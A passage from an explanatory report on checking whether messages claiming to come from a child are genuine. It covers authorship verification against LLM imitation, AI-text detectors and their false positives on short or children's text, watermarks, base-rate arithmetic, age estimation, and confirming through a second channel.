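4. Compare the result with scores from pairs of texts whose authors are known. This shows how similar two texts by one person usually are, and how similar two texts by different people can be by chance.
5. Decide which side of a threshold the score falls on, or report how strongly it supports each explanation.

One of the simplest methods breaks each text into overlapping sequences of nine characters. If A is the set of sequences in the known writing and B the set in the disputed text, their similarity is

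|A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|)

The overlap coefficient is the number of sequences that appear in both texts, divided by the number in the text with fewer. The score is 1 when every sequence in that text also appears in the other. Newer methods use a neural network to turn each text into a vector, then measure the distance between the vectors.

Forensic scientists prefer to express the result as a likelihood ratio:

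LR = P(score | same author) / P(score | different authors)

A ratio of 3 means the score is three times as probable if the named person wrote the text as if someone else did. Researchers usually report the logarithm of the ratio, which is positive when the evidence favours the named person, negative when it favours someone else, and close to zero when it is inconclusive.

The probability that the person wrote the text depends on both the ratio and everything else the recipient knows. Suppose an unknown number and a request for money lead a father to think fraud is nine times as likely as a genuine message. The odds that his son wrote it are then 1 to 9. If the style comparison gives a ratio of 3 in the son's favour, the odds become 3 to 9, a probability of 25%, so the father should still ring his son before he pays.

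### Imitations by GPT-4o

Zeng and Nini tested whether GPT-4o could imitate a person's writing well enough to get past established authorship verification methods. They used three collections of real writing: emails by 76 employees of the energy company Enron, text messages and chats by 46 people, and posts by 60 British Twitter users. They gave the model samples of one person's writing and asked it to rewrite somebody else's text in that person's style. Within each collection, every imitation started from the same text, so differences in content could not affect the results. They tried four kinds of instructions, from a single sentence to a procedure with several stages, and ran six verification methods on the output.

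Most of the imitations failed. The large majority of the log-likelihood ratios were negative, and no kind of instruction worked consistently better than the others. The methods rejected the imitated Twitter posts most firmly and the emails least firmly. AdHominem, a neural method, often gave inconclusive scores near zero.

Some methods rejected GPT-4o's imitations more reliably than they rejected ordinary writing by the wrong person. On the emails, the rejection rate of a neural method called LUAR was 69% higher for the imitations than for other people's genuine emails. Because a rejection rate can't exceed 100%, LUAR can have rejected at most 100/1.69, or about 59%, of the genuine emails by other people, so it wrongly accepted at least 41% of them. In that collection, an impostor who typed the message themselves would have had a better chance of passing than one who used GPT-4o to imitate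 the victim.

GPT-4o may have failed because it doesn't repeat itself enough. People reuse favourite words and phrases, and the model's imitations were more varied than the target's own writing in all three collections. Zeng and Nini suggest that LUAR and another neural method, STAR, may be partly detecting machine-written text. If so, both methods could also reject a genuine message that a daughter had asked a chatbot to polish.

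The study tested only simple use of a single model, which was old by the time the paper appeared in March 2026. It also did not test people, and Zeng and Nini point out that an imitation that verification software rejects may still deceive the victim's family.

### Six newer models

Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, repeated the exercise with models available in January 2026. They started with 2,144 people who had written at least six Amazon reviews and chose the 100 whose style varied least. Each model read three reviews by one person, about 2,100 words in all, and wrote a new review of a different type of product in the same style. It wrote four reviews per person, using each combination of two sets of examples and two sets of instructions, for a total of 400 reviews per model and 2,400 altogether.

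Gupta and Ishihara used LUAR to measure the distance between each imitation and the real reviews, where a smaller distance means a more similar style. Two real reviews were 0.197 apart on average if the same person wrote them and 0.371 apart if different people did. The threshold that best separated these two groups was 0.265, and an imitation passed if its distance was below that.

The table shows how often each model passed and, for each set of instructions, how many sentences it copied word for word from the examples. The second set told the models not to copy.

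| Model | Imitations that passed | Sentences copied, minimal instructions | Sentences copied, told not to copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% | 743 | 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% | 11 | 17 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% | 38 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0% | 13 | 1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 34 | 47 |

Gemini 3 Pro did far better than the others, but largely by reusing the person's own sentences, more than three per review. People repeat themselves much less. Gupta and Ishihara compared one half of each person's reviews with the other half and found only 58 identical sentences across all 100 people. An analyst who has the original messages can find this copying by searching for repeated sentences, but one who relies only on a similarity score would take it as evidence that the text is genuine.

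A stranger who made no attempt at imitation would probably have passed more often than the other models did. Gupta and Ishihara's figures imply that the distances between different people had a standard deviation of about 0.071. The threshold is 0.106 below the average of those distances, or about 1.5 standard deviations. If the distances follow a bell curve, roughly 7% of reviews by a random other person would pass. This rough estimate fits what happened with the Enron emails. The models' own style seems to make their writing less like human writing in general, as well as less like that of the person they are imitating.

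The 100 reviewers should also be easier to imitate than ordinary writers, whose writing varies more. Within the group, imitations were closer for reviewers who wrote more consistently, with a rank correlation of 0.66 for Gemini and 0.51 for Claude.

None of this proves that verification is secure. Gupta and Ishihara cite an earlier study by Alperin and colleagues in which more strategic impersonation attacks, using openly available models, succeeded up to 78% of the time. They also warn that their own results are a snapshot and that researchers should repeat the tests as models improve. The two 2026 studies support only the narrower conclusion that someone who simply asks a chatbot to write like a particular person is unlikely to get past a careful comparison with enough of that person's real writing.

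### Why the method suits children poorly

Neither study looked at children's writing, and the conditions that made verification work are mostly missing from a child's messages.

The most serious problem is message length. For the Twitter posts, Zeng and Nini used 2,000 words and punctuation marks of known writing and 500 of disputed writing. Their disputed "text message" was many messages joined together. Gupta and Ishihara compared reviews of about 700 words. The pupils who played DoppelBot wrote messages that averaged 9 characters, or about two short words. Reaching 500 words would take around 250 such messages. A method that compares sequences of nine characters would get only one sequence from a message of average length.

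Parents can more easily find samples of their child's writing for comparison, since they may have years of the child's messages on their phones. A moderator or police officer usually has much less. A teacher has schoolwork, but a child who writes careful paragraphs in an essay may text with no punctuation, so a difference between essays and texts isn't evidence of a different author.

A child's style also changes quickly, so a ten-year-old's messages from last year may differ from this year's because she is older. The analyst could allow for this by accepting a bigger difference as normal, but then more impostors would pass. Gupta and Ishihara avoided the problem by choosing the most consistent 5% of their reviewers, but an analyst checking a particular child's message can't choose the writer.

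Preparing the text for analysis may remove useful clues. Before running their tests, Zeng and Nini deleted emojis and standardised words that people had stretched out for emphasis, which makes sense when comparing adults across different kinds of writing. But a mother might recognise her son by the emoji he always uses and the number of letters he adds to "please".

When the child is invented, verification can at most check whether the same person wrote several appeals. That could expose a careless hoaxer who writes every letter without a language model. The check is riskier when a model may be involved. Gupta and Ishihara found that each model has a recognisable style, so two real pupils who used the same chatbot could look like one author.

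### Confirming through a second channel

A parent can check whether a message is genuine without analysing it. Santander UK advises people to ring back on a number they already know and trust. If a message claims to come from a son with a new phone, but he answers his old one and knows nothing about the change, the parent knows the message is fake, however well it copied his style.

The parent has to choose the channel for checking the message. Criminals can make a call appear to come from a familiar number, so a call that seems to be from the son proves little, and a cloned voice could make the call more convincing. The people who spoke to Anthony Godby Johnson by telephone had the same problem, because their second channel came from the same source as the story they needed to check.

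Ringing the usual number doesn't always settle the matter. The son may really have lost his phone, or he may be in a lesson or asleep. The fraudster's story leads the parent to expect no answer, so an unanswered call can seem to confirm it. The Independent passes on advice not to panic if there is no immediate answer. The parent can try a friend, the other parent or the child's school, or wait to see the child in person. Waiting is harder if the message says that the child is stranded, and it delays help if the child really is in trouble.

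A stolen phone or hijacked account is harder to deal with, because the impostor controls the channel the parent trusts. The killer who texted from Danielle Jones's phone was using her real number, so a text back would have reached him, but asking to speak to her might have exposed him.

An agreed question or password helps in these cases. The consumer group Which? suggests that families set up a password in advance, and Pickard-Whitehead recommends asking about a shared memory or family detail. The DoppelBot players discovered the same technique when they asked about the colour of the wall. A good question has an answer that the child knows immediately and that is not written down anywhere. A pet's name is a poor choice if the child has posted photographs of the pet, and anything the family has discussed by message is unsafe once somebody else can read the account. For the same reason, the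 family should agree the password face to face and replace it after using it in a chat.

Children can also forget a password, especially when they are frightened, so a wrong answer should prompt another check rather than convince the parent that the message is fake. The method works only if the parent remembers to use it while someone is pressing for money. The banks and advice services that recommend these checks don't say how often people under pressure carry them out. A family rule that nobody sends money before speaking to the child may be easier to follow than advice to look out for suspicious messages, because it applies even when the parent suspects nothing.

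When the child is invented, the recipient has no saved number to call and no shared memory to ask about. A charity or newspaper has to find someone who can vouch for the child, such as a head teacher, and look up the school's number itself instead of using one from the letter. Donors can give through an organisation that already knows the family. But a real child may be writing to a stranger because the adults around her are the problem. If the recipient insists that a parent confirm the story, the child may get no help, and the person she fears may learn that she asked for it.

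## Detecting machine-written text in a child's voice

When nobody can vouch for a child, a moderator may have only the text to judge by. An AI-text detector needs no information about the supposed writer. If detectors work on children's messages, the fourth premise, that a workable check exists, would hold at least for checking whether a machine wrote the text.

Asking a chatbot whether a passage is machine-written is highly unreliable, according to *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (Hao, 2026), a review from the testing organisation ETS. More reliable methods measure how predictable the words are, learn from labelled examples, or look for a mark that the model left while writing.

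### Measuring predictability

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a detector can run a passage through a model and check how probable each token was. Machine-written text tends to consist of tokens that models find probable, while people make more unexpected choices. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁))

Here n is the number of tokens, and the sum runs over all of them. The perplexity is 4 if the model gave every token a probability of one in four, and 50 if it gave every token a probability of one in fifty. The detector flags a passage when its perplexity is below a chosen threshold.

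Other detectors use variations of this idea. Log-rank uses each token's position in the model's list of likely candidates, and Binoculars compares perplexity across two models. These methods need no training examples, but they do need a suitable scoring model, a sensible threshold and enough tokens for a stable average.

### Learning from labelled examples

A classifier learns from passages labelled as human or machine-written. Some classifiers use features that researchers choose, such as measures of style or perplexity. Others are language models fine-tuned on the raw text, which learn their own distinguishing features. According to Hao, the fine-tuned classifiers are usually slightly more accurate, but their decisions are hard to explain, and they can do much worse on new genres or on text from unfamiliar models.

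A classifier for children's chat would need many real messages by children and machine-written imitations of them. Children's private messages are rightly hard to collect, and the imitations would have to come from the models people use.

For *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) generated 505,159 social media posts on controversial topics using a mixture of public and fine-tuned models. Detectors could find the posts when the researchers assumed knowledge of the model and access to it, but detection dropped sharply when they assumed that the model's owner had fine-tuned it privately. The best imitations of particular people in *IMPersona* also came from fine-tuned models, so detectors may be least reliable against the users who put in the most effort.

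### Watermarks

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a model's developer builds into its output. In a common version, a secret rule divides the possible next tokens into a green list and a red list before each choice, and the model slightly favours green ones. A reader notices nothing. Someone who knows the rule can count the green tokens and work out how surprising the total would be in unmarked text. If half of all tokens are green by chance, the test statistic for g green tokens out of n is

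z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4)

A watermarked model that picks green tokens 75% of the time would produce about 150 of them in a 200-token passage, giving a z-score of 7.1. Fewer than one in a billion unmarked passages would score that high. In a 10-token message, the model would produce seven or eight green tokens. Unmarked messages of that length contain at least eight green tokens 5.5% of the time, so such a count is weak evidence of a watermark.

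Janga and Zhan (2026) point out in *How Short Is Too Short?* that a watermark's false positive rate can be calculated from theory, without estimating it from samples of human writing. This makes watermarks attractive for checking children's writing, because a child who writes simply should be no more likely than anyone else to match the secret pattern.

A watermark requires the developer's cooperation, and Hao notes that developers can't add one to models already in circulation. Editing the text can also weaken a watermark. So although a watermark can be good evidence that a particular model wrote a long text, the absence of one doesn't show that a person wrote it.

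### Why short messages are hard

A one-word reply contains no evidence of who wrote it, because a girl, a man and a model could all write the same word. Hao calls it effectively meaningless to ask whether a single word or brief phrase is AI-generated.

A message of ten or twenty tokens contains some evidence, but not much. Most predictability scores are averages over tokens, and an average varies more when it covers fewer of them. Its standard deviation is proportional to 1/√n, so human scores spread about 4.5 times as widely at 10 tokens as at 200. More of them then fall on the wrong side of a fixed threshold. Janga and Zhan derive how the false positive rate α changes:

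α(n) = 1 − Φ(z √(n/n₀))

The threshold was set on texts of n₀ tokens, where it lay z standard deviations from the average human score. Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below x. A threshold that wrongly flags 5% of human passages at 200 tokens should wrongly flag 36% at 10 tokens. The formula assumes the average human score is the same at both lengths.

Janga and Zhan tested this on encyclopedia articles, news and product reviews, with machine text from two small open models. The table shows the share of machine-written passages that each of three detectors caught when the researchers set a separate threshold for each length, aiming for 5% false positives. The last column shows Binoculars' false positives when they used the 200-token threshold for every length.

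| Tokens | Log-likelihood caught | Log-rank caught | Binoculars caught | Binoculars' false positives, one threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7% | 2.9% | 10.5% | 29.4% |
| 20 | 5.1% | 4.6% | 13.0% | 24.0% |
| 50 | 9.7% | 9.4% | 21.6% | 16.7% |
| 100 | 20.8% | 21.1% | 29.3% | 19.1% |
| 200 | 36.3% | 37.0% | 59.1% | 6.8% |

At 10 tokens, the log-likelihood detector, which uses the average log-probability of the tokens, caught 3.7% of machine-written passages and wrongly flagged 4.8% of human ones. A flag was therefore no evidence that a machine had written the passage. Adjusting the threshold can control false positives, as it did here, but can't supply the information needed to distinguish machine-written passages from human ones.

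Applying a threshold set on long passages to short ones doesn't always cause more false accusations. With log-likelihood, short human passages scored lower on average than long ones, so the 200-token threshold wrongly flagged only 1.0% of them at 10 tokens. It also caught fewer machine-written passages. Testing a detector only on essays therefore doesn't show whether it will wrongly flag more human-written short messages or miss more machine-written ones.

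Janga and Zhan suggest that a detector should return no verdict when a text is too short. When they required a detector to catch at least 80% of machine-written passages, none of the three could give a verdict at any length they tested. They estimate that the log-likelihood detector would need about 1,100 tokens to reach 80%. The required length grows with the inverse square of the average difference per token between human and machine text, so an imitation that halves the difference quadruples the amount of text the detector needs.

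The DoppelBot players' messages averaged perhaps two or three tokens, so a moderator would need 70 to 100 of them to reach even 200 tokens. Joining an account's messages is sensible, but it works best if the same person or program wrote all of them. Hao says no general method can reliably identify text written partly by a human and partly by a machine.

Detecting machine-written text is easier for a teacher than for a moderator of children's chats. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) points out that teachers know the question a pupil was answering and can require a minimum length. A moderator can't require children to write longer messages.

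### Better results from commercial tools

Janga and Zhan's detectors are free tools built on fairly old models, so they don't show how well the best detectors perform. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) and an older free one. They used 1,992 human passages written before 2020 and a matching set from each of four language models.

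About 160 of the human passages were under 50 words. On these, Pangram wrongly flagged none of the blog posts or news passages, 1.9% of product reviews and 2.5% of restaurant reviews. It caught nearly all the machine-written passages in most categories. GPTZero's false positive rates were also low, between 0% and 3.3%, but it missed more machine text, including 44% of the short news passages by one model (apparently four out of nine). Jabarian and Imas left Originality.ai out of this comparison because it rejected some of the passages as too short.

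This is the best evidence that detection can work on short text. But 50 words is long for a game chat message, and a product review has a subject and a purpose that a message like "lol ok" lacks. The results also depend on the thresholds, which Jabarian and Imas set separately for each genre in their main test, to suit the same passages they were scoring. On a scale from 0 to 1, Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1 for novels. A moderator would need a large set of messages of known origin to find the best threshold for children's chat.

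Social media posts are closer to chat. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026), the best detector's score for separating human from machine posts rose by about 7.5% as posts grew from 50 characters to more than 150. This suggests that even a few more sentences help, although 50 characters is already more than five times the length of the average message in DoppelBot.

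### Whether children's writing looks machine-made

A young child who writes about a pet in short sentences, repeating common words, may produce text that a language model can easily predict. A detector that flags predictable text could then mistake the child's writing for a machine's. Children also misspell words, leave out punctuation and change the subject, which makes their writing harder to predict. It isn't obvious which effect is stronger. Children who write plainly and spell well may be the most likely to have their writing misclassified.

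The main warning comes from research on non-native English writers, whose writing can also be simple. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays as machine-written. All seven flagged the same 18 essays, which had lower perplexity than the rest.

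The same experiment included 88 essays by American eighth-graders, aged about 13 or 14, and the detectors almost always correctly identified them as human-written. Being of school age was therefore not enough to make a writer's work look machine-made. However, the essays came from a public collection, and some of the detectors may have been trained on it or on similar essays.

OpenAI gave an early warning about children in particular. It released a classifier in January 2023 and withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy. OpenAI reported in *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) that the tool caught 26% of machine-written text in a difficult test and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. It called the tool very unreliable below 1,000 characters and said nobody could reliably identify very predictable text.

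That announcement does not list children's writing among the tool's limitations. But theSkimm, a newsletter company, reported that OpenAI had also acknowledged the tool might misidentify children's writing, because adults wrote its training samples. TechCrunch's *OpenAI releases tool to detect AI-generated text, including from ChatGPT* (2023) also mentions children's text among the tool's limits. This limitation was a reasonable inference from the training data and shouldn't be read as a measured error rate.

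In October 2026, GPTZero told users that its training data was still mostly English prose by adults, and that it was more accurate on text similar to that data. It also said that schools should not use its results to punish students.

Testing a detector on adults' writing can't establish how well it works on children's, because a threshold that suits one kind of text may not suit another. Janga and Zhan used one log-likelihood threshold for all their 50-token passages and wrongly flagged 13.2% of the human passages from Wikipedia but 0.8% of those from news articles, although the overall rate was close to the intended 5%. A detector with an acceptable average could likewise do badly on ten-year-olds' writing, and testers wouldn't notice unless they reported children's results separately.

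### Tests on pupils' essays

In the largest of these tests, Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (*Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, 2025) ran 16 free detectors on 41,743 persuasive essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 12, roughly ages 11 to 18.

In a test on equal numbers of teenage pupils' and machine-written essays, the best detector, Desklib, caught 96.0% of the machine-written ones. Its precision, the share of its flags that were right, was 97.6%, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 2.4% of the pupils' essays. Binoculars caught 82.5% and wrongly flagged about 12%. Several other detectors did worse than guessing.

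Stowe and colleagues then looked for unfair differences between groups of pupils. Most detectors were more likely to flag essays by pupils who were still learning English, but the effect was usually small. It was both statistically significant and substantial in four of the 16 detectors. More accurate detectors tended to show less bias.

Seven detectors flagged essays by non-White English learners significantly more often than other pupils' essays, but only one did so for White English learners. Group size may explain part of this contrast. There were 9,443 essays by non-White learners and only 1,221 by White learners, so a difference of the same size would be less likely to reach statistical significance for the White learners.

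In *BAID*, Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025) broke down the results of four free detectors by school grade and age. They don't state clearly how they calculated their scores, but they treat low recall as a sign that a detector is mistaking human writing for AI. On that reading, Desklib, one of the detectors, recognised 89% of eighth-graders' essays and 93% of twelfth-graders' as human. For blog posts, the figures were 92% for teenagers and 80% for people in their forties. These results don't suggest that detectors mistake teenagers' ordinary writing for AI much more often than adults'.

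Desklib's recall was 12% on sentences in Gen Z slang and 41% on the same sentences rewritten in standard English. The low score for standard English suggests that length was part of the problem, since these were single sentences rather than essays, but the gap between the two scores suggests that slang made it worse. This result deserves more attention than the grades do, because a teenager's chat looks more like the slang sentences than like a persuasive essay.

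Detection may depend on the conditions in which pupils write as well as on who they are. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) argues that text may look more machine-made when the writer has to follow a fixed form. If so, differences between groups may partly come from the kind of writing each usually does. A detector could wrongly flag a pupil's structured school essay but not the same pupil's chat messages, so error rates measured on essays can't be assumed to hold for messages.

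None of these tests included children younger than about 11 or private chat messages. They measured false positives on human essays and misses on ordinary machine-written essays. A test for child-voiced text would need samples from models prompted to write as children, and such text is harder to detect.

### What happens when a model imitates someone

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, tested commercial detectors on deliberate imitation in 2026. It collected 495 pre-ChatGPT passages of about 500 words each by 99 established authors, divided equally between blogs, fiction and scientific writing. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote 297 passages in response to plain requests and another 297 in the style of particular authors.

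Pangram is a trained classifier that its founder has called a black box, according to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*. GPTZero measures how predictable a text is (perplexity) and how much that predictability varies within the text (burstiness). Originality.ai is a classifier trained on a large collection of labelled text.

| Result | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
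|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Plainly generated passages missed | 0% | 1% | 0.3% |
| All imitations missed | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| Imitated fiction missed | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Imitated blogs missed | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| Imitated scientific writing missed | 25% | 24% | 29% |

The detectors caught almost everything the models wrote in their usual style, but missed far more when the models imitated an author. The highest miss rate was 48% (16 of 33 passages), for Pangram on scientific writing by Gemini. With so few passages, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to two thirds.

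Epoch AI did not test child-voiced text or short messages. The writers imitated in its study were adults with a substantial body of published work. Detectors did worse on imitated text, which is a reason to expect trouble with a model that writes as a child. But they still caught at least 95% of the imitations of fiction writers, who also have distinctive voices. Models also left traces of their own style when they imitated Amazon reviewers in Gupta and Ishihara's experiment. A 500-word story in a child's voice might therefore be fairly easy to detect, but a two-line message might not be. Nobody has published a test that would settle either case.

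Users must also decide how to treat a "mixed" result, which Pangram and GPTZero return when they classify a text as part human and part AI. Epoch AI counted mixed results as misses because its machine-written passages contained no human writing. Counting them as detections would have lowered Pangram's miss rate on imitations from 10% to 6%.

Counting mixed verdicts as detections increases false positives. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran Pangram and GPTZero on university application essays from before ChatGPT. Both had very low false positive rates when only the plain "AI" verdict counted. Pangram's rate was much higher when the researchers also counted mixed verdicts, and GPTZero's rose about tenfold when they counted mixed verdicts and also accepted less confident ones.

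### How many flags would be right

In *OpenAI's text classifier won't calm fears about AI-written homework*, Tarran (2023) used the reasoning doctors apply to screening tests to show how a low base rate affects the results of OpenAI's classifier.

Suppose a hypothetical service has 100,000 accounts that write as children. Of these, 500 are fakes run with a language model, and real children wrote everything on the other 99,500. A detector that catches 80% of the fakes and wrongly flags 2% of the children would flag 400 fakes and 1,990 children. Only about one in six of its 2,390 flags would be correct.

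In general, if b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

db / (db + f(1 − b))

The next table keeps the same detector and changes only the number of fakes.

| Fakes among 100,000 accounts | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 1,999 | 2% |
| 500 | 400 | 1,990 | 17% |
| 2,500 | 2,000 | 1,950 | 51% |
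| 5,000 | 4,000 | 1,900 | 68% |
| 20,000 | 16,000 | 1,600 | 91% |

As fakes become more common, the number of true flags rises, but the number of children wrongly flagged hardly changes until fakes become very common. With this detector, a flag is more likely to be right than wrong only when fakes make up more than about 2.4% of accounts. No source gives the true share of fakes among children's accounts on any service.

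A service can raise the share of correct flags by checking only accounts that are already under suspicion, such as those that other users have reported. If one in five of these accounts is fake, nine out of ten flags are right. However, the service will miss fake accounts that have not aroused suspicion.

Reducing false positives raises the share of correct flags more than catching more fakes does. If the detector caught all 500 fakes, only 20% of its flags would be right. If it still caught 80% but wrongly flagged 0.5% of children instead of 2%, the share would rise to 45%. Jabarian and Imas recommend that users first set the highest false positive rate they can accept, then choose the detector that misses the fewest fakes at that rate.

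Showing that a detector's false positive rate is low enough takes a lot of data. Pangram and GPTZero wrongly flagged none of Epoch AI's 495 human passages, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. At that rate, a detector would wrongly flag almost 600 of the 99,500 children, even if it worked as well on children's writing as on that of published authors.

Detection is much worse on short messages. Binoculars caught about 10% of 10-token passages at a false positive rate of 5% to 6%. If the invented service used it on one such message from each account, only about one flag in a hundred would be right. Checking every message instead would falsely flag more children. If each message has an independent 2% chance of a false flag, a child who sends 50 has a 64% chance of at least one. The admissions study found the same effect on a smaller scale, with more false positives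 per applicant than per essay, because each applicant had submitted several essays.

How much false positives matter depends on what happens after a flag. If a moderator only reads the conversation, a wrongly flagged child loses some privacy and the moderator spends a few minutes. If the service automatically closes flagged accounts, 1,990 children lose their accounts.

In schools, people can easily treat a weak signal as proof. Michigan Public's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025) describes an American pupil whose teacher lowered her grade after a detector gave a 30.76% probability that she had used AI. By the tool's estimate, she probably hadn't. She asked the teacher to try another detector and got no reply. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused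 them of using AI for an assignment. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. Some of the accusations may have been true, but even a modest share of false ones would affect many pupils.

### Correct flags on real children

The calculation so far assumes that real children write without help. Many use chatbots for schoolwork, and some probably use them for messages too. Suppose that 5% of the real children in the invented service have a chatbot write or heavily rewrite their messages, and that the detector also flags 80% of this group. It would then flag 3,980 of these children, 400 fakes and about 1,890 children who wrote everything themselves. About 70% of the flagged accounts would have sent machine-written text, but only 6% would be fake.

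A better detector would flag even more of the children who use chatbots. A child who only asks a chatbot for corrections is harder to classify. *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) found that detectors were more likely to flag human writing after a language model had made even minor improvements to it.

Keystroke records would not separate these cases either. Hao reports that pauses, corrections and bursts of typing can help show whether a person composed an essay or copied it, at least where an exam system records every keystroke. But a girl who pastes in a polished message would still look suspicious, while an adult who makes up a child's messages while typing would show the normal signs of human writing.

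Finally, suppose another 500 adults on the invented service pose as children and type every word themselves. Their text is human, so the detector would flag them at the same rate as it wrongly flags real children who write without help, which is about 2%, or 10 people.

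## Estimating a writer's age, and checks that do not rest on the text

Age estimation could catch adults posing as children who type every word themselves and so escape an AI-text detector. It can work only if people of different ages write differently and an impostor can't hide the difference.

### How software infers age from writing

Like many AI-text detectors, age-estimation software learns from labelled examples, but the labels are the writers' ages. It may use features such as sentence length and how often certain words appear. Given new writing, it estimates either the writer's age in years or a probability for each of several age bands, such as 9 to 12 and 13 to 15.

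For ages in years, the usual measure of accuracy is the mean absolute error, the average gap between the estimate and the true age:

MAE = (1/n) Σ |estimateᵢ − ageᵢ|

A program that estimates age can have a small mean absolute error and still mistake one child in ten for an adult. For example, if it is off by one year for nine children and estimates that a tenth, who is 12, is 23, its mean absolute error is 2 years.

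*Aged to Perfection* (2025) sorted speakers of conversational English into age bands using simple features of the text and got about 64% right. Strong intensifiers and words like "mate" were typical of young adults, while "work" and "need" were typical of older ones. How good 64% is depends on the sizes of the bands, since a program that always guessed the same band would score 50% if half the speakers belonged to it. The study also found that language changed gradually with age, with no clear gaps between teenagers, young adults and adults. A 17-year-old and a 19-year-old may talk much alike, but a service has to count one as a child and the other as an adult.

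Errors in estimating age can be small when every speaker is a child. In *Beyond Length*, Gemini 2.5 Pro estimated children's ages from their utterances with an average error of 1.03 years, compared with about 1.3 years for Mixtral, an older open model. Vocabulary variety alone was a poor guide to age because children of quite different ages had the same score. However, a model that can estimate a real child's age to within about a year may still be unable to tell a 14-year-old from a man imitating one.

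Wording alone can also make children seem too old. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026) compared models' age estimates from recordings of children with those from exact transcripts of the same speech. The transcripts raised the estimates by 2.2 years for Gemini, 1.0 for GPT-4o and 7.0 for Nemotron, and all three models' estimates were closer to the right range with the recordings. A service that used such estimates to look for adults among children would tend to suspect real children of being adults. The bias may be smaller in typed chat, where spelling and punctuation offer clues that a transcript lacks.

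Formal writing causes the same mistake when the writer is a teenager. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six language models three handwritten exam answers about happiness, by people aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old had written cautiously and abstractly, while the 45-year-old mentioned season tickets for ice hockey. In one test, the models had to match the answers to the three writers' ages and genders. In another, they had to estimate the ages without being given options, and Lee counted an estimate as right if it was within three years of 17 or was a range that included 17.

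| Model | Matched the 17-year-old's answer correctly | Estimated the 17-year-old's age correctly | Average confidence when matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 92% | 26% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 33% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50% | 17% | 64% |
| Grok 4.5 | 19% | 0% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 0% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 10% | 0% | 88% |

Random matching would be right a third of the time. Even Claude, which rarely failed at matching, usually misjudged the age when it had no list to choose from, as is the case for a service reading a message from an unknown account. The least accurate model was also the most confident.

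Lee chose three texts because they went against expectations and ran them many times rather than testing many teenagers, so the results can't show how often models misjudge age in general. They do show that the models took formality, which a writer can vary to suit the reader, as a sign of age. One extra sentence asking the models to consider that people adapt their writing to their audience improved one model's accuracy by 21 percentage points and made another's almost perfect, but did not detectably help the three weakest models.

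### The Isis software

The best-known evidence for age estimation comes from Isis, the Lancaster project in which most pupils failed to spot adults posing as children. *Software developers tackle child grooming on the net* (2010) reports that the project's software correctly identified the writer as a child or an adult in 47 of 50 web chats, including chats in which an adult posed as a child. The Engineer reported that the researchers also hoped to track offenders across the internet by their "stylistic footprints".

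With only 50 chats, a score of 94% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 84% to 98%. The published figure also doesn't separate children mistaken for adults from adults mistaken for children. If 25 of the chats were by children and all three errors were among them, the software wrongly flagged 12% of the children. On a service with few adults posing as children, it would then flag far more children than adults, which is the same problem AI-text detectors have when little of the text is AI-written.

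The pupils had spent months producing chats to help the researchers improve the software. If the 50 test chats came from the same school, the test was easier than it would have been with strangers from other places. Slang has also changed since 2010.

The result still suggests that an adult who imitates a child by hand leaves traces he doesn't notice. The pupils went by things an adult can easily fake, while the software used patterns that the adults had apparently not thought to change.

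### When a model supplies the cues

An adult who has a language model write his messages no longer leaves those traces, because he doesn't choose the words. The model produces words that a child of the stated age would be likely to use, and age-estimation software recognises children by much the same associations between words and age. A better imitation therefore leaves fewer signs of an adult for the software to detect.

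In effect, the software compares how probable a text would be from a child and from an adult:

P(text | child) / P(text | adult)

If a model reproduced children's writing perfectly, this ratio would have the same distribution for its messages as for real children's. A threshold that let through 95% of real children's messages would then let through 95% of the model's, and no improvement to the software could change that.

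The mistakes current models make when writing as children don't reliably point to an adult. GPT-4's simulated children spoke in sentences that were too long and complex, which might lead age-estimation software to overestimate their age. Claude put too many spelling errors in its simulated essays by weak pupils, so the software might underestimate the writer's age and the text would pass even more easily as a child's.

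No published study seems to have run age-estimation software on text that a model wrote in a child's voice. The closest evidence concerns human estimates and comes from Hassan and colleagues' study, in which Norwegian professionals misjudged the ages of simulated children by about as much as those of real children.

Developers could train age-estimation software on language models' imitations of children, but the software would then partly be an AI-text detector. Like other such detectors, it would have difficulty with short messages and tend to flag children who use chatbots. Ordinary age-estimation software may already overestimate the age of a girl who has a chatbot tidy up her messages, because it could classify the chatbot's careful sentences as an adult's.

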